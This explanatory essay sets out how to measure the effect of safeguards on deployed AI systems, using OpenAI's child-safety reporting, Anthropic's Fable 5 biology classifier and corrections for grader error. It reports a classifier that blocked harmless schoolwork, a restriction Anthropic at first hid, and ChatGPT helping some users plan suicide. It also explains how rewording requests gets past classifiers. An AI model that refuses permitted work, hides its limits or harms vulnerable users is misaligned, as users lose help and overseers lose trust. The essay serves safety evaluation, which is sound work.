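# How to tell whether a deployed AI safeguard works while users, models and attackers are all changing

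## Why before-and-after numbers mislead when everything is growing

A safeguard on a deployed AI system is any measure a company takes to reduce the harm the system does, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a change in what the model refuses, a written usage policy, an age limit or an account ban. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, add and change safeguards all the time, and they, their regulators and the public want to know whether each one worked. Comparing the number of bad incidents before and after launch, the obvious test, is close to worthless for a fast-growing AI product, because the number of users, the model, the people trying to misuse it and the tools that count the misuse can all change between the two counts.

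### Where safeguards act

Child safety is a useful first case because OpenAI's measures there cover most of the range of safeguards. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (OpenAI, 2025) starts with the terms of access. The company's usage policies forbid using its services to sexualize anyone under 18, and they bind both ordinary users and outside developers who build apps on its models. The terms of access also include age limits and parental controls.

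Other safeguards act on the request. When someone uploads an image, OpenAI compares it with digital fingerprints of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that people have already verified. This method, called hash matching, cannot recognize new images. Companies therefore pair it with a classifier, a model that estimates whether an unfamiliar image might be CSAM (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*).

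Developers can also intervene when the model answers. They train the model to refuse, and they can run more classifiers over the conversation to catch a harmful reply that the training failed to prevent.

The last safeguard acts on the user's account. Human reviewers at OpenAI look at what the classifiers flag, and the company bans the user and reports the case. In November 2026 it added a milder measure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT now interrupts attempts to find abusive material, warns the user and directs them to help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours.

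Where a safeguard acts determines which number should change. A refusal or a blocked upload makes an attempt less likely to succeed. A ban or a warning is meant to reduce the number of attempts, though OpenAI acknowledges that some banned people open new accounts.

### The comparison nobody can observe

The effect of a safeguard is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred over the same period without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every evaluation method needs a substitute for it. A before-and-after comparison uses the level of harm before the safeguard, which works if nothing else that affects harm has changed since.

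A before-and-after comparison is confounded when something else that affects harm changed along with the safeguard. The difference between the two totals then combines both effects, and you can't separate them using the totals alone. Growth in users can hide the benefit of a good safeguard, while a new model that happens to refuse more can make a useless one look effective.

When a company adds a safeguard during a period of growth, the timing is usually not a coincidence. In WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that towards the end of 2024 the company had invested in more capacity to review and act on reports, to keep pace with user growth. Because the growth prompted the investment, any before-and-after comparison would include both changes.

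### Four things that move together

In August 2025 the head of ChatGPT announced that the app had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. If nothing else changed, four times the users would mean four times the harm. But other things rarely stay the same. People who join later may ask for different things than earlier users did, and may mean harm more or less often.

Before-and-after numbers can also reflect changes to the model and the product around it. A new model may refuse more reliably than the old one, or be easier to persuade. It may also do things the old one could not. People can upload illegal images only where a product accepts images, and OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that allowing image uploads in more parts of its products contributed to the rise in its reports.

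**Attackers** are anyone who tries to get something harmful out of the system, skilled or not. OpenAI describes users who upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them in detail, and others who present the same material as fictional role-play. Unlike the rest of this list, attackers react to the safeguard. If a warning deters someone, the prevented attempt is part of the safeguard's effect. An analyst who adjusts for the fall in attempts as if it were unrelated to the safeguard will remove that part of the effect from the estimate.

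Replacing a detection tool can change the number of flagged images even when the amount of abuse stays the same. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, its newest image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, of which about 300 would be abusive, so the share of correct flags would rise from 30% to about 58%. Anyone using the number of flags to measure abuse would wrongly conclude that it had almost halved.

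Detection can also drift when the classifier stays the same and the images change. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that, in OpenAI's published test results, the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images that carried the tag "Black", against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the results. They raise this as a matter of unequal protection, which it is. It is also a measurement problem, since a product that spreads into new countries will see its overall detection rate move with the mix of children in the images. (Analysts can correct a count for detection errors, if they know how large the errors are.)

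### An accounting of harm

A simple identity keeps the moving parts separate:

harm = conversations × share that are harmful attempts × pass-through rate × severity

The pass-through rate is the share of harmful attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted despite the safeguard. Severity is the average damage per success. It can rise as models become more capable, but the example below holds it constant, so harm depends only on the number of successes.

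Suppose a product has 100 million conversations a week. Ten in every 100,000 are harmful attempts, and half of those succeed. A year later it has 400 million conversations a week, 12 in every 100,000 are harmful attempts, and a new safeguard lets only a fifth of those through.

| | First week | A year later | A year later, had half still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million | 400 million |
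| Harmful attempts per 100,000 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmful attempts | 10,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Pass-through rate | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Successes | 5,000 | 9,600 | 24,000 |

Successes rose by 92% because conversations quadrupled and the attempt share grew by a factor of 1.2, which outweighed the pass-through rate's fall to 0.4 times its earlier level (4 × 1.2 × 0.4 = 1.92). A newspaper could accurately report that harm nearly doubled after the safeguard came in. The company could reply, just as accurately, that successes per 100,000 conversations fell by 52%, from 5 to 2.4, and its safety team could add that the pass-through rate fell by 60%. To keep successes at 5,000 a week, the safeguard would have had to cut the pass-through rate by 79%, to about 10%.

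The last column is a guess at what would have happened without the safeguard. If it is correct, the safeguard prevented 14,400 successes that week. The guess assumes that nothing except the safeguard changed the pass-through rate, and that the safeguard didn't affect how many people tried.

Suppose the first assumption is false, and a new model released that year would have cut the pass-through rate to 35% even without the safeguard. Then the counterfactual is 16,800 successes, and the safeguard prevented 7,200, half as many as it seemed. Or suppose instead that the second is false, and without the safeguard's bans there would have been 15 attempts per 100,000 instead of 12. Then the counterfactual is 30,000 successes, and the safeguard prevented 20,400. The first two columns are the same in every case, and only the counterfactual column, which nobody can observe, changes.

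### The reports to NCMEC

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, the clearinghouse where American companies must by law report apparent child sexual exploitation. Its counts of these reports are among the few public numbers about serious misuse of AI products.

According to WIRED, OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024. OpenAI itself reports sending 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Someone could easily mistake this 79-fold increase for proof that the company's safeguards had collapsed.

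Part of the increase in reports comes from each report covering less content. The 947 reports in 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, more than three per report. The 75,027 reports in 2025 covered 74,559 pieces, or about one each. The increase measured in pieces of content is 23-fold. Neither figure measures the number of offenders or distinct images, because OpenAI may file several reports on the same user or piece of content, and it sends supplemental reports on the worst cases.

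Reported content grew 23-fold while users grew fourfold, so reported content per user rose a bit less than sixfold. This estimate is rough because the user figure compares one August with another. Image uploads, the extra review capacity and a real rise in abuse could each explain some of the increase per user, but no one can tell from OpenAI's figures how much each contributed.

Even a perfect split would leave the main question open, because of what a report is. OpenAI says it reports all instances of CSAM, "including uploads and requests". A request that the model refused still produces a report. So the count follows a different identity from the one for harm:

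reports = harmful attempts × share detected × reports per detected attempt

The number of reports depends on how many harmful attempts there are and what share the company detects (plus whatever it reports by mistake), not on the pass-through rate. Suppose the invented product detects 20% of 10,000 harmful attempts in the first week and 60% of 48,000 a year later, with one report for each. Reports rise from 2,000 to 28,800, more than 14-fold. The increase is the same whether the safeguard cut the pass-through rate to a fifth or did nothing and half the attempts still succeeded. A higher count can come from better detection or from more abuse.

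For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content, both up 69% from a year earlier. Reading the slower growth as a success would be just as wrong. Attempts or detection may have levelled off, or offenders may have found ways to avoid notice.

The national totals have the same weakness on a larger scale. NCMEC's *Generative AI* page gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million for 2025, more than 22 times the 2024 figure. But over 1.1 million of those came from Amazon AI Services alone, which was scanning data collected to train its models. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon removed the material before training. These reports involve no user, request or answer, so they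 should not be counted as harm from a deployed product.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies the subject and wrote about the reports for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, knew that a mid-year figure of 380,000 need not mean 380,000 AI-generated images, but she could not tell from the number what Amazon was doing and could only speculate. Bloomberg later wrote that every one of the reports was a hash match to known abuse material. Amazon also concedes that it tends to over-report, according to NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material*. In 2024, Amazon and all its subsidiaries had sent 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

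Without Amazon, the 2025 total is around 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down much of it. More than 7,000 reports concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, more than 30,000 attempts to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts, and more than 145,000 people who used AI tools to alter existing abuse files. These total about 182,000, or 12% of the headline number, which includes Amazon. In about 133,000 other reports, NCMEC could not determine AI's role.

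New laws also change the counts. The REPORT Act of 2024 required platforms to report child sex trafficking, and their trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new requirement and considers the higher figure more realistic. The twelvefold rise means that more of the existing crime is being reported.

These problems call for caution in using CyberTipline totals to judge safeguards, but they are not faults in the CyberTipline itself, whose job is to get cases to the police. OpenAI's next figures will need the same caution, because they will cover the second half of 2026, which includes the first weeks of the new warnings. Under the scheme, as Newsroom America describes it, repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and ultimately to account closure or a report to the authorities. If some people who now get a warning would previously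 have been reported immediately, that alone will lower OpenAI's count of reports. The count will also fall if the warnings work and people stop trying.

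## Decide what effect the safeguard is supposed to have

The question "Did the safeguard work?" can have several true answers. A filter can make most harmful attempts fail without persuading anyone to stop trying. It can also shift misuse from one product to a competitor's and block thousands of harmless requests. An analyst therefore has to decide which effect to measure before choosing the data. Statisticians call the exact effect a study sets out to measure its estimand. Defining it means stating what is being tested, whom it affects, what it is compared with, and over what period.

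### The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. The company's tests had given it reason to worry about misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one exercise in which small teams used the underlying model to plan a defense of crops against an engineered pathogen. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. A model that can replace a specialist in that work might also do so for someone building a weapon.

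In the Claude apps, when the classifier flags a request, the request goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets that model's answer with a notice about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) get no answer unless they have set up a fallback.

On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons, but the announcement gave no catch rate.

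"Generally" covers a wide range of performance. Classifiers that catch 95% and 99% of harmful attempts both generally trigger, but the first has a pass-through rate of 5%, five times that of the second.

### Five effects of one classifier

For the launch classifier, an analyst could define the main effects like this:

| Question | Unit | Population | Compared with | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
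| Do harmful attempts succeed less often? | An attempt, including retries | Attempts to get weapons help from Fable 5 | The same attempts without the classifier | Four weeks |
| Do people make fewer attempts? | A user | Everyone with access to Fable 5 | The same users without the classifier | Several months, as people need time to give up |
| Is there less harm on this product? | A successful attempt | All Fable 5 traffic | Fable 5 without the classifier in the same months | Several months |
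| Is there less harm anywhere? | A person or group seeking a weapon | Everyone who might try, with any tool | The same world without the classifier | Years |
| How often does it block harmless requests? | A harmless request | Harmless biology requests to Fable 5 | The same requests without the classifier | Four weeks |

A classifier looks better than it is when its success is measured per request instead of per attempt, where an attempt includes every rewording of the same request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises users that editing a message before retrying often helps. That helps a student with a harmless question, but an attacker can do it too. Suppose the classifier stops 90% of harmful requests, and an attacker tries up to ten wordings, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through. The attacker then succeeds 65% of the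 time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real retries aren't independent, and a ban may end them early, but the pass-through rate per attempt can still be far above the rate per request.

The gap may be wider for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Intervene* that the effect of a check on an agent depends on the context and on what the agent does later. An agent that fails at one step may find another route, so it makes sense to measure the effect over the whole task.

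The classifier could also raise or lower the number of attempts. A visible block may convince someone to give up, but it also shows them exactly which message to reword. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable's biology blocks were visible from the start, while Anthropic at first hid a restriction on AI research and reversed course after complaints.

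A safeguard can reduce harm on one product without reducing harm in the world, and another Fable 5 safeguard is probably an example. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get past the model's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new cybersecurity classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic also tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit involved. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. So it did very well on successes per attempt, but it made false refusals worse and probably did almost nothing to reduce harm in the world. Biology may be different, because Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable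 5 could give an attacker capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

Evidence from a single product can't show whether a safeguard reduces misuse overall. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. With one exception, the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or the closely related Mythos models. Fable's safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 was also available for only a small part of that period, and the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic found. Even if the safeguards did deter attackers, some may have used Opus instead.

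### Which requests count

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports several very different rates that outside testers got from the same safeguards: about 8% of tasks in one broad index of AI ability, about 35% in a test of long tasks, and nearly 100% of one company's biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates can all be correct, because sessions and tasks are different units and test writers ask about biology more often than ordinary users do.

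The false-refusal rate should be measured on harmless requests only. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, which blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The 36% mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects, so I would not use it to estimate how often real users met a false refusal. The test is still decent evidence that the classifier blocked ordinary schoolwork.

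The cost of a false refusal varies too. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when the testers counted each block as a failure. Someone using a Claude app is closer to the higher score, and a developer who hasn't set up a fallback is closer to the lower one. (What a refusal makes people do next is a separate effect.)

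An analyst also has to decide whether the population includes traffic that the safeguard should have covered but didn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's older biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse there. A study of only the screened conversations would have measured how well the classifiers work when they run, but measuring the effect of the company's decision to deploy them requires including the 133 million exchanges they did not screen.

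### One update, four headline numbers

The August update cut biology fallbacks, but users also see fallbacks on other topics. The reported cuts in total fallbacks were about 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (an assistant for office work), 17% on Claude Code (a coding agent) and 7% on the API. If fallbacks on other topics stayed the same, then:

cut in all fallbacks = biology's share of fallbacks × cut in biology fallbacks

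Dividing each total by 85% gives the share that biology must have had before the update, if the 85% cut held everywhere.

| Surface | Cut in all fallbacks | Implied biology share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| API | 7% | 8% |

One change to one classifier therefore gives four headline numbers, and the differences between them may have nothing to do with how well it works. Programmers, for example, rarely ask about biology, so most of their fallbacks had other causes. The estimated biology shares depend on how large a cut in biology fallbacks is assumed. On the API, a 7% cut in total fallbacks would also fit a biology share of 14% and a cut of only half in biology fallbacks.

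The percentage drop in total fallbacks also depends on other safeguards. Suppose Claude Code had 100 fallbacks before the update, 20 of them about biology, and the update removed 17 of those 20, a 17% cut in the total. If 40 of the other 80 came from the stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic had added on July 1, there would have been only 60 fallbacks without that classifier, and removing the same 17 would have been a 28% cut.

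None of the four numbers (79%, 65%, 20% and 8%) measures safety. All four would have looked better if Anthropic had switched the biology classifier off entirely.

Even the 85% figure has two meanings. In August it meant the fall in biology-related fallbacks. When Anthropic launched the next model, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks were harmless in this way and 100 were dual-use or harmful. An 85% cut in only the harmless ones would remove 765 fallbacks, or 76.5% of the total. Both figures can be exactly 85% on the same traffic only if nearly every fallback was harmless and elementary, or if blocks on the more dangerous requests also fell by 85%. Loose wording seems more likely to me than such a fall in blocks on dangerous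 requests, but Anthropic could have ruled out that fall by stating which requests the figure covered.

### The classifier or the whole launch

Anthropic launched the biology classifier alongside others for cybersecurity, frontier AI development and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to spot new attacks, and still ran its older, narrower classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. Removing the biology classifier would therefore still leave other safeguards in place.

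The difference matters because safeguards overlap. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, the classifier alone would stop 90% of them, and training the model to refuse would alone stop 80%. If the two fail independently, the successes are:

| | No classifier | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 1,000 | 100 |
| Refusal training | 200 | 20 |

The package prevents 980 successes. Adding the classifier prevents 900 if the model has no refusal training, but only 180 if it does. Their separate effects add up to 1,700, more than the number of attempts. If the two fail on the same attempts, the bottom right cell is 100 instead of 20, and the training adds nothing once the classifier is in place. A company deciding whether to drop the classifier needs to know the classifier's effect given everything else it runs, while a regulator asking whether the launch was acceptable needs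 to know the effect of the package.

The regulator also needs a realistic comparison. In the system card, Anthropic judged that its measures against novel biological weapons significantly reduced the risk relative to deploying Fable 5 without them. But Anthropic said in August that the alternative to a very broad classifier was holding the model back for weeks or months. The classifier prevented harm compared with releasing Fable 5 unprotected, but it also made possible a release that may have added some harm compared with not releasing the model. Both comparisons are legitimate, and people who argue about whether a safeguard "reduced risk" are often using different ones.

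A policy change can also look like an improvement in the classifier. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, but acknowledged that this was partly because it now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Allowing requests that used to be blocked reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

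### This model or its successor

An estimate for Fable 5 may not hold for its successor. Anthropic found that the model underlying Fable 5.1 had greater chemical and biological capabilities than its predecessor, and kept the same safeguards. If the same share of attacks got past them, each successful attack could do more damage.

The protection from a block also depends on the weaker model that answers instead. A block withholds the difference between Fable's help and the fallback model's help, so each block can protect less when the fallback model improves, even if the classifier's catch rate stays the same. By August, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

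*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets standards for experiments on people who use AI, advises treating a single study's findings as evidence about one specific configuration. For a safeguard, the configuration includes the classifier version, the main model and the fallback model. If a company wants to claim that a safeguard will protect the next model, it should state that claim in advance and test the safeguard again on that model.

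### Set the pass mark before launch

With five effects and four surfaces, an analyst has 20 comparisons to choose from. If the safeguard does nothing and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Principles and Guidelines* uses a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would reduce this to about 10%. Naming one or two main outcomes before seeing the data helps more, because it leaves the analyst fewer comparisons to choose from.

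A plan for the August update could have required harmless biology fallbacks to drop by at least 70% on a fixed sample weighted to match real traffic. It could also have required the pass-through rate to stay below 2%, measured on attempts by skilled testers with a set number of retries. The update would have had to meet both conditions, since a company can always meet the first by blocking less. The plan would also have named the grader, the number of test attempts and the version of every model involved, and committed the company to restoring the old classifier if the update failed the safety condition.

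The 70% and 2% are invented, and choosing real values means deciding how much extra risk to accept in exchange for easier access to medical answers. People can argue about that more honestly before they know which side the results favor. Afterwards they may be tempted to move the threshold, and any change can look as if it was made to suit the results. Anthropic used to define its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons as AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web, it now requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and the company says its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new definition. Outsiders who have a dated copy of the old one can judge the models against both.

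## Measure a rare harm in live traffic

After deciding which effect to measure, an analyst usually estimates the harm's prevalence, the share of conversations, messages or users in which it occurs. For serious harms, this share is often around one in a thousand or lower. At that prevalence, a grader (the person or model that labels each conversation as harmful or not) can correctly label 99.5% of harmless conversations and still raise mostly false alarms.

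### Define the harm and draw the sample

Companies count only the harms they have thought to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, while ChatGPT was offering to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

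A usable definition gives the signs to look for and the unit to count, and it separates the user's behavior from the model's. For example, a person writing about suicide is a different event from the model answering that person badly, and a change in how the model answers should reduce only the bad answers.

The sample should be a random draw from all the traffic the safeguard covers, but some traffic is always missing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and anything with a file attached. Those exclusions protect privacy, but people trying to misuse the product may be more likely than others to opt out or use a temporary chat. A prevalence estimate from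 such a sample applies only to the filtered traffic and could understate deliberate misuse.

### Correct for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

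Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI graders:

true prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 0.60% of a million conversations, with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. The table compares that case with two small changes.

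| | Starting point | Fewer flags | Slightly worse grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 0.60% | 0.55% | 0.60% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.45% |
| Corrected prevalence | 0.126% | 0.063% | 0.063% |
| Correct flags per million | 1,006 | 503 | 503 |
| False flags per million | 4,994 | 4,997 | 5,497 |

At a flag rate of 0.60%, only about one flag in six is correct. If the rate falls to 0.55%, a drop of 8%, the harm halves, because almost all the flags that disappeared were correct. But the estimate also halves if the flag rate stays at 0.60% and the grader's specificity is 99.45% rather than 99.5%. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the assumed specificity therefore has the same effect on the estimate as a safeguard that halves the harm.

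If the grader's error rates stay constant, the absolute fall in harm is much easier to estimate than the percentage fall. If the flag rate falls from 0.60% to 0.55%, prevalence falls by about 0.063 percentage points whether specificity is 99.45%, 99.5% or 99.9%. But the percentage fall is 100%, 50% or 10%, respectively. A company that reports only that harm halved is therefore relying on a figure that depends heavily on specificity, which it may barely know.

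The correction is also unreliable when the grader is weak. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the intervals can then widen sharply. No formula can correct for a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI grader recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns in live agents that carry out transactions for users, and that it flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. That batch may have had no failures or many that the grader couldn't detect, so only human labels can put a limit on the true rate.

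The same work points out that it is easy to confuse a grader's sensitivity to kinds of failure with its sensitivity to individual messages when filling in the formula. All inputs to the correction must use the same unit.

### Attach an interval

A flagged rate based on a million machine-graded conversations is misleadingly precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) treated machine predictions as true in several real tasks, and in every one the resulting confidence interval missed the correct value.

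A confidence interval should include uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers resampled their papers 10,000 times. Each time, they also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from distributions that reflected the small size of the test set, then recalculated the correction for grader error. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

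That study estimated specificity from 94 pairs, so the estimate is uncertain by about 3.6 percentage points either way. That margin may be tolerable for something common, but it would be useless for a harm that occurs in 0.126% of conversations. Even with 10,000 hand-labeled harmless conversations, a specificity of 99.5% is uncertain by 0.14 points. In the example above, this gives a prevalence interval from zero to about 0.30%, and grading another million conversations by machine would hardly narrow it. Estimating specificity to within 0.05 points takes about 76,000 hand-labeled harmless conversations.

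*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing how many harmful and harmless test cases to label in order to shorten the confidence interval. With the example's numbers, the best split is about 140 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Safety teams tend to collect harmful conversations, which can be used to estimate sensitivity but not specificity.

### Spend human labels where they count

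People can label a sample of the traffic directly instead of estimating the grader's error rates. A random sample would waste most of their time, since only about 13 in 10,600 conversations would be harmful. In **stratified sampling**, the analyst groups conversations by how likely the grader rates them to be harmful, then has people label a larger share of the conversations in the higher-rated groups. The analyst corrects for this uneven sampling by reweighting the results. If people labeled one in ten conversations from a group, each harmful one they find counts as ten.

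| Group | Conversations | Human labels | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 600 | 101 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Near misses | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Everything else | 974,000 | 8,000 | 0 | about 122 | 0 |

The estimate is 1,210 harmful conversations in a million, or 0.121%. People found no harm in the 8,000 conversations they labeled from the group in the last row, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 8,000, which would mean 365 more harmful conversations. Allowing for that, the interval runs from roughly 0.10% to 0.18%, compared with 0.07% to 0.21% for a random sample with the same number of labels. The last group is tedious to label, but it is the only place where the analyst can discover harm that the grader misses entirely. Finding a single case there would raise the estimate by 10%.

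Prediction-powered inference also combines human and machine labels. It corrects the machine's average over all the traffic by adding the average difference between human and machine labels on a small random sample. Suppose people label a random 20,000 of the million conversations and find 27 harmful (0.135%), while the machine flagged 124 of the same conversations (0.62%). The difference is −0.485 percentage points. The machine's rate over all million conversations is 0.60%, so the corrected estimate is 0.115%.

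*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased even if the machine is biased, but for rare harms it is noisy. In the example, the machine's many false flags make the simple version about twice as uncertain as an estimate from the 27 human findings alone. A tuned version gives the machine less weight. The best weight here is about 0.17, which makes the estimate 0.132%.

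*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. The example's grader has an R² of only about 0.13, despite its 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, so it saves about 13% of the human labels. When harm is this rare, stratified sampling is a better use of the same grader.

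The simple formula also requires the labeled conversations to come from the same distribution as the rest, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. A company does not meet this condition if its reviewers see only flagged conversations, as is usual in moderation teams.

### Keep the measuring tool still

A comparison over time needs the same grader throughout. Williams and colleagues fix the grader's instructions before a model's release and repeat the measurement on real traffic afterwards. An analyst should also fix the grader's model version and flagging threshold, since a change in either can raise or lower the flagged rate.

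OpenAI's self-harm scores show what can happen otherwise. The company tests its models in long simulated conversations with a difficult user and reports the share of their messages that comply with its policies. It published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May and *GPT-5.6* (2026) in August.

| Model | Score in May | Score in August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |
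| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | | 0.901 |

The two older models' scores fell by 7 to 11 points between the reports, and their ranking reversed. OpenAI says that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, and that it tests the latest version of each older model, so either the test or the models may have changed. In the August results, GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly better than GPT-5.5 Instant and clearly worse than the June update. Comparing its 0.901 with GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.913 from May would instead make it look slightly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant.

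When a company has to replace its grader, it should run the new one on old traffic as well. Suppose the old grader flagged 0.60% of September's conversations, and the new one flags 0.45% of September's and 0.42% of October's. By the new grader's measure, the rate fell 7%. Comparing the old grader's September rate with the new grader's October rate would show a 30% fall, most of it due to the change of grader. A team that doesn't keep old conversations long enough to regrade them needs to run both graders side by side before the switch.

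A frozen grader's error rates can still change when the content it grades changes. For example, a new model might add a crisis hotline to every answer, and a grader that treats hotlines as a sign of a good answer would start to miss bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. A safeguard that changes the model's answers may well break that assumption, so people should label some fresh conversations from before and after the launch.

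A blocking classifier should never be the only measure of its own success. Suppose it recognizes and stops 800 of 1,000 harmful attempts. If the company then runs the same classifier on everything that got through, it will find no harm, although 200 attempts succeeded. People, or a grader that misses different things, have to do the check, and they have to include the traffic that the classifier let through.

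### OpenAI's study of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the fullest public example of this kind of measurement. It reports on an October 3, 2025 update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, and covers three areas. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, analyzing the model's responses or rating them.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
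|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in production, against the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses by clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant responses on hard automated tests, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

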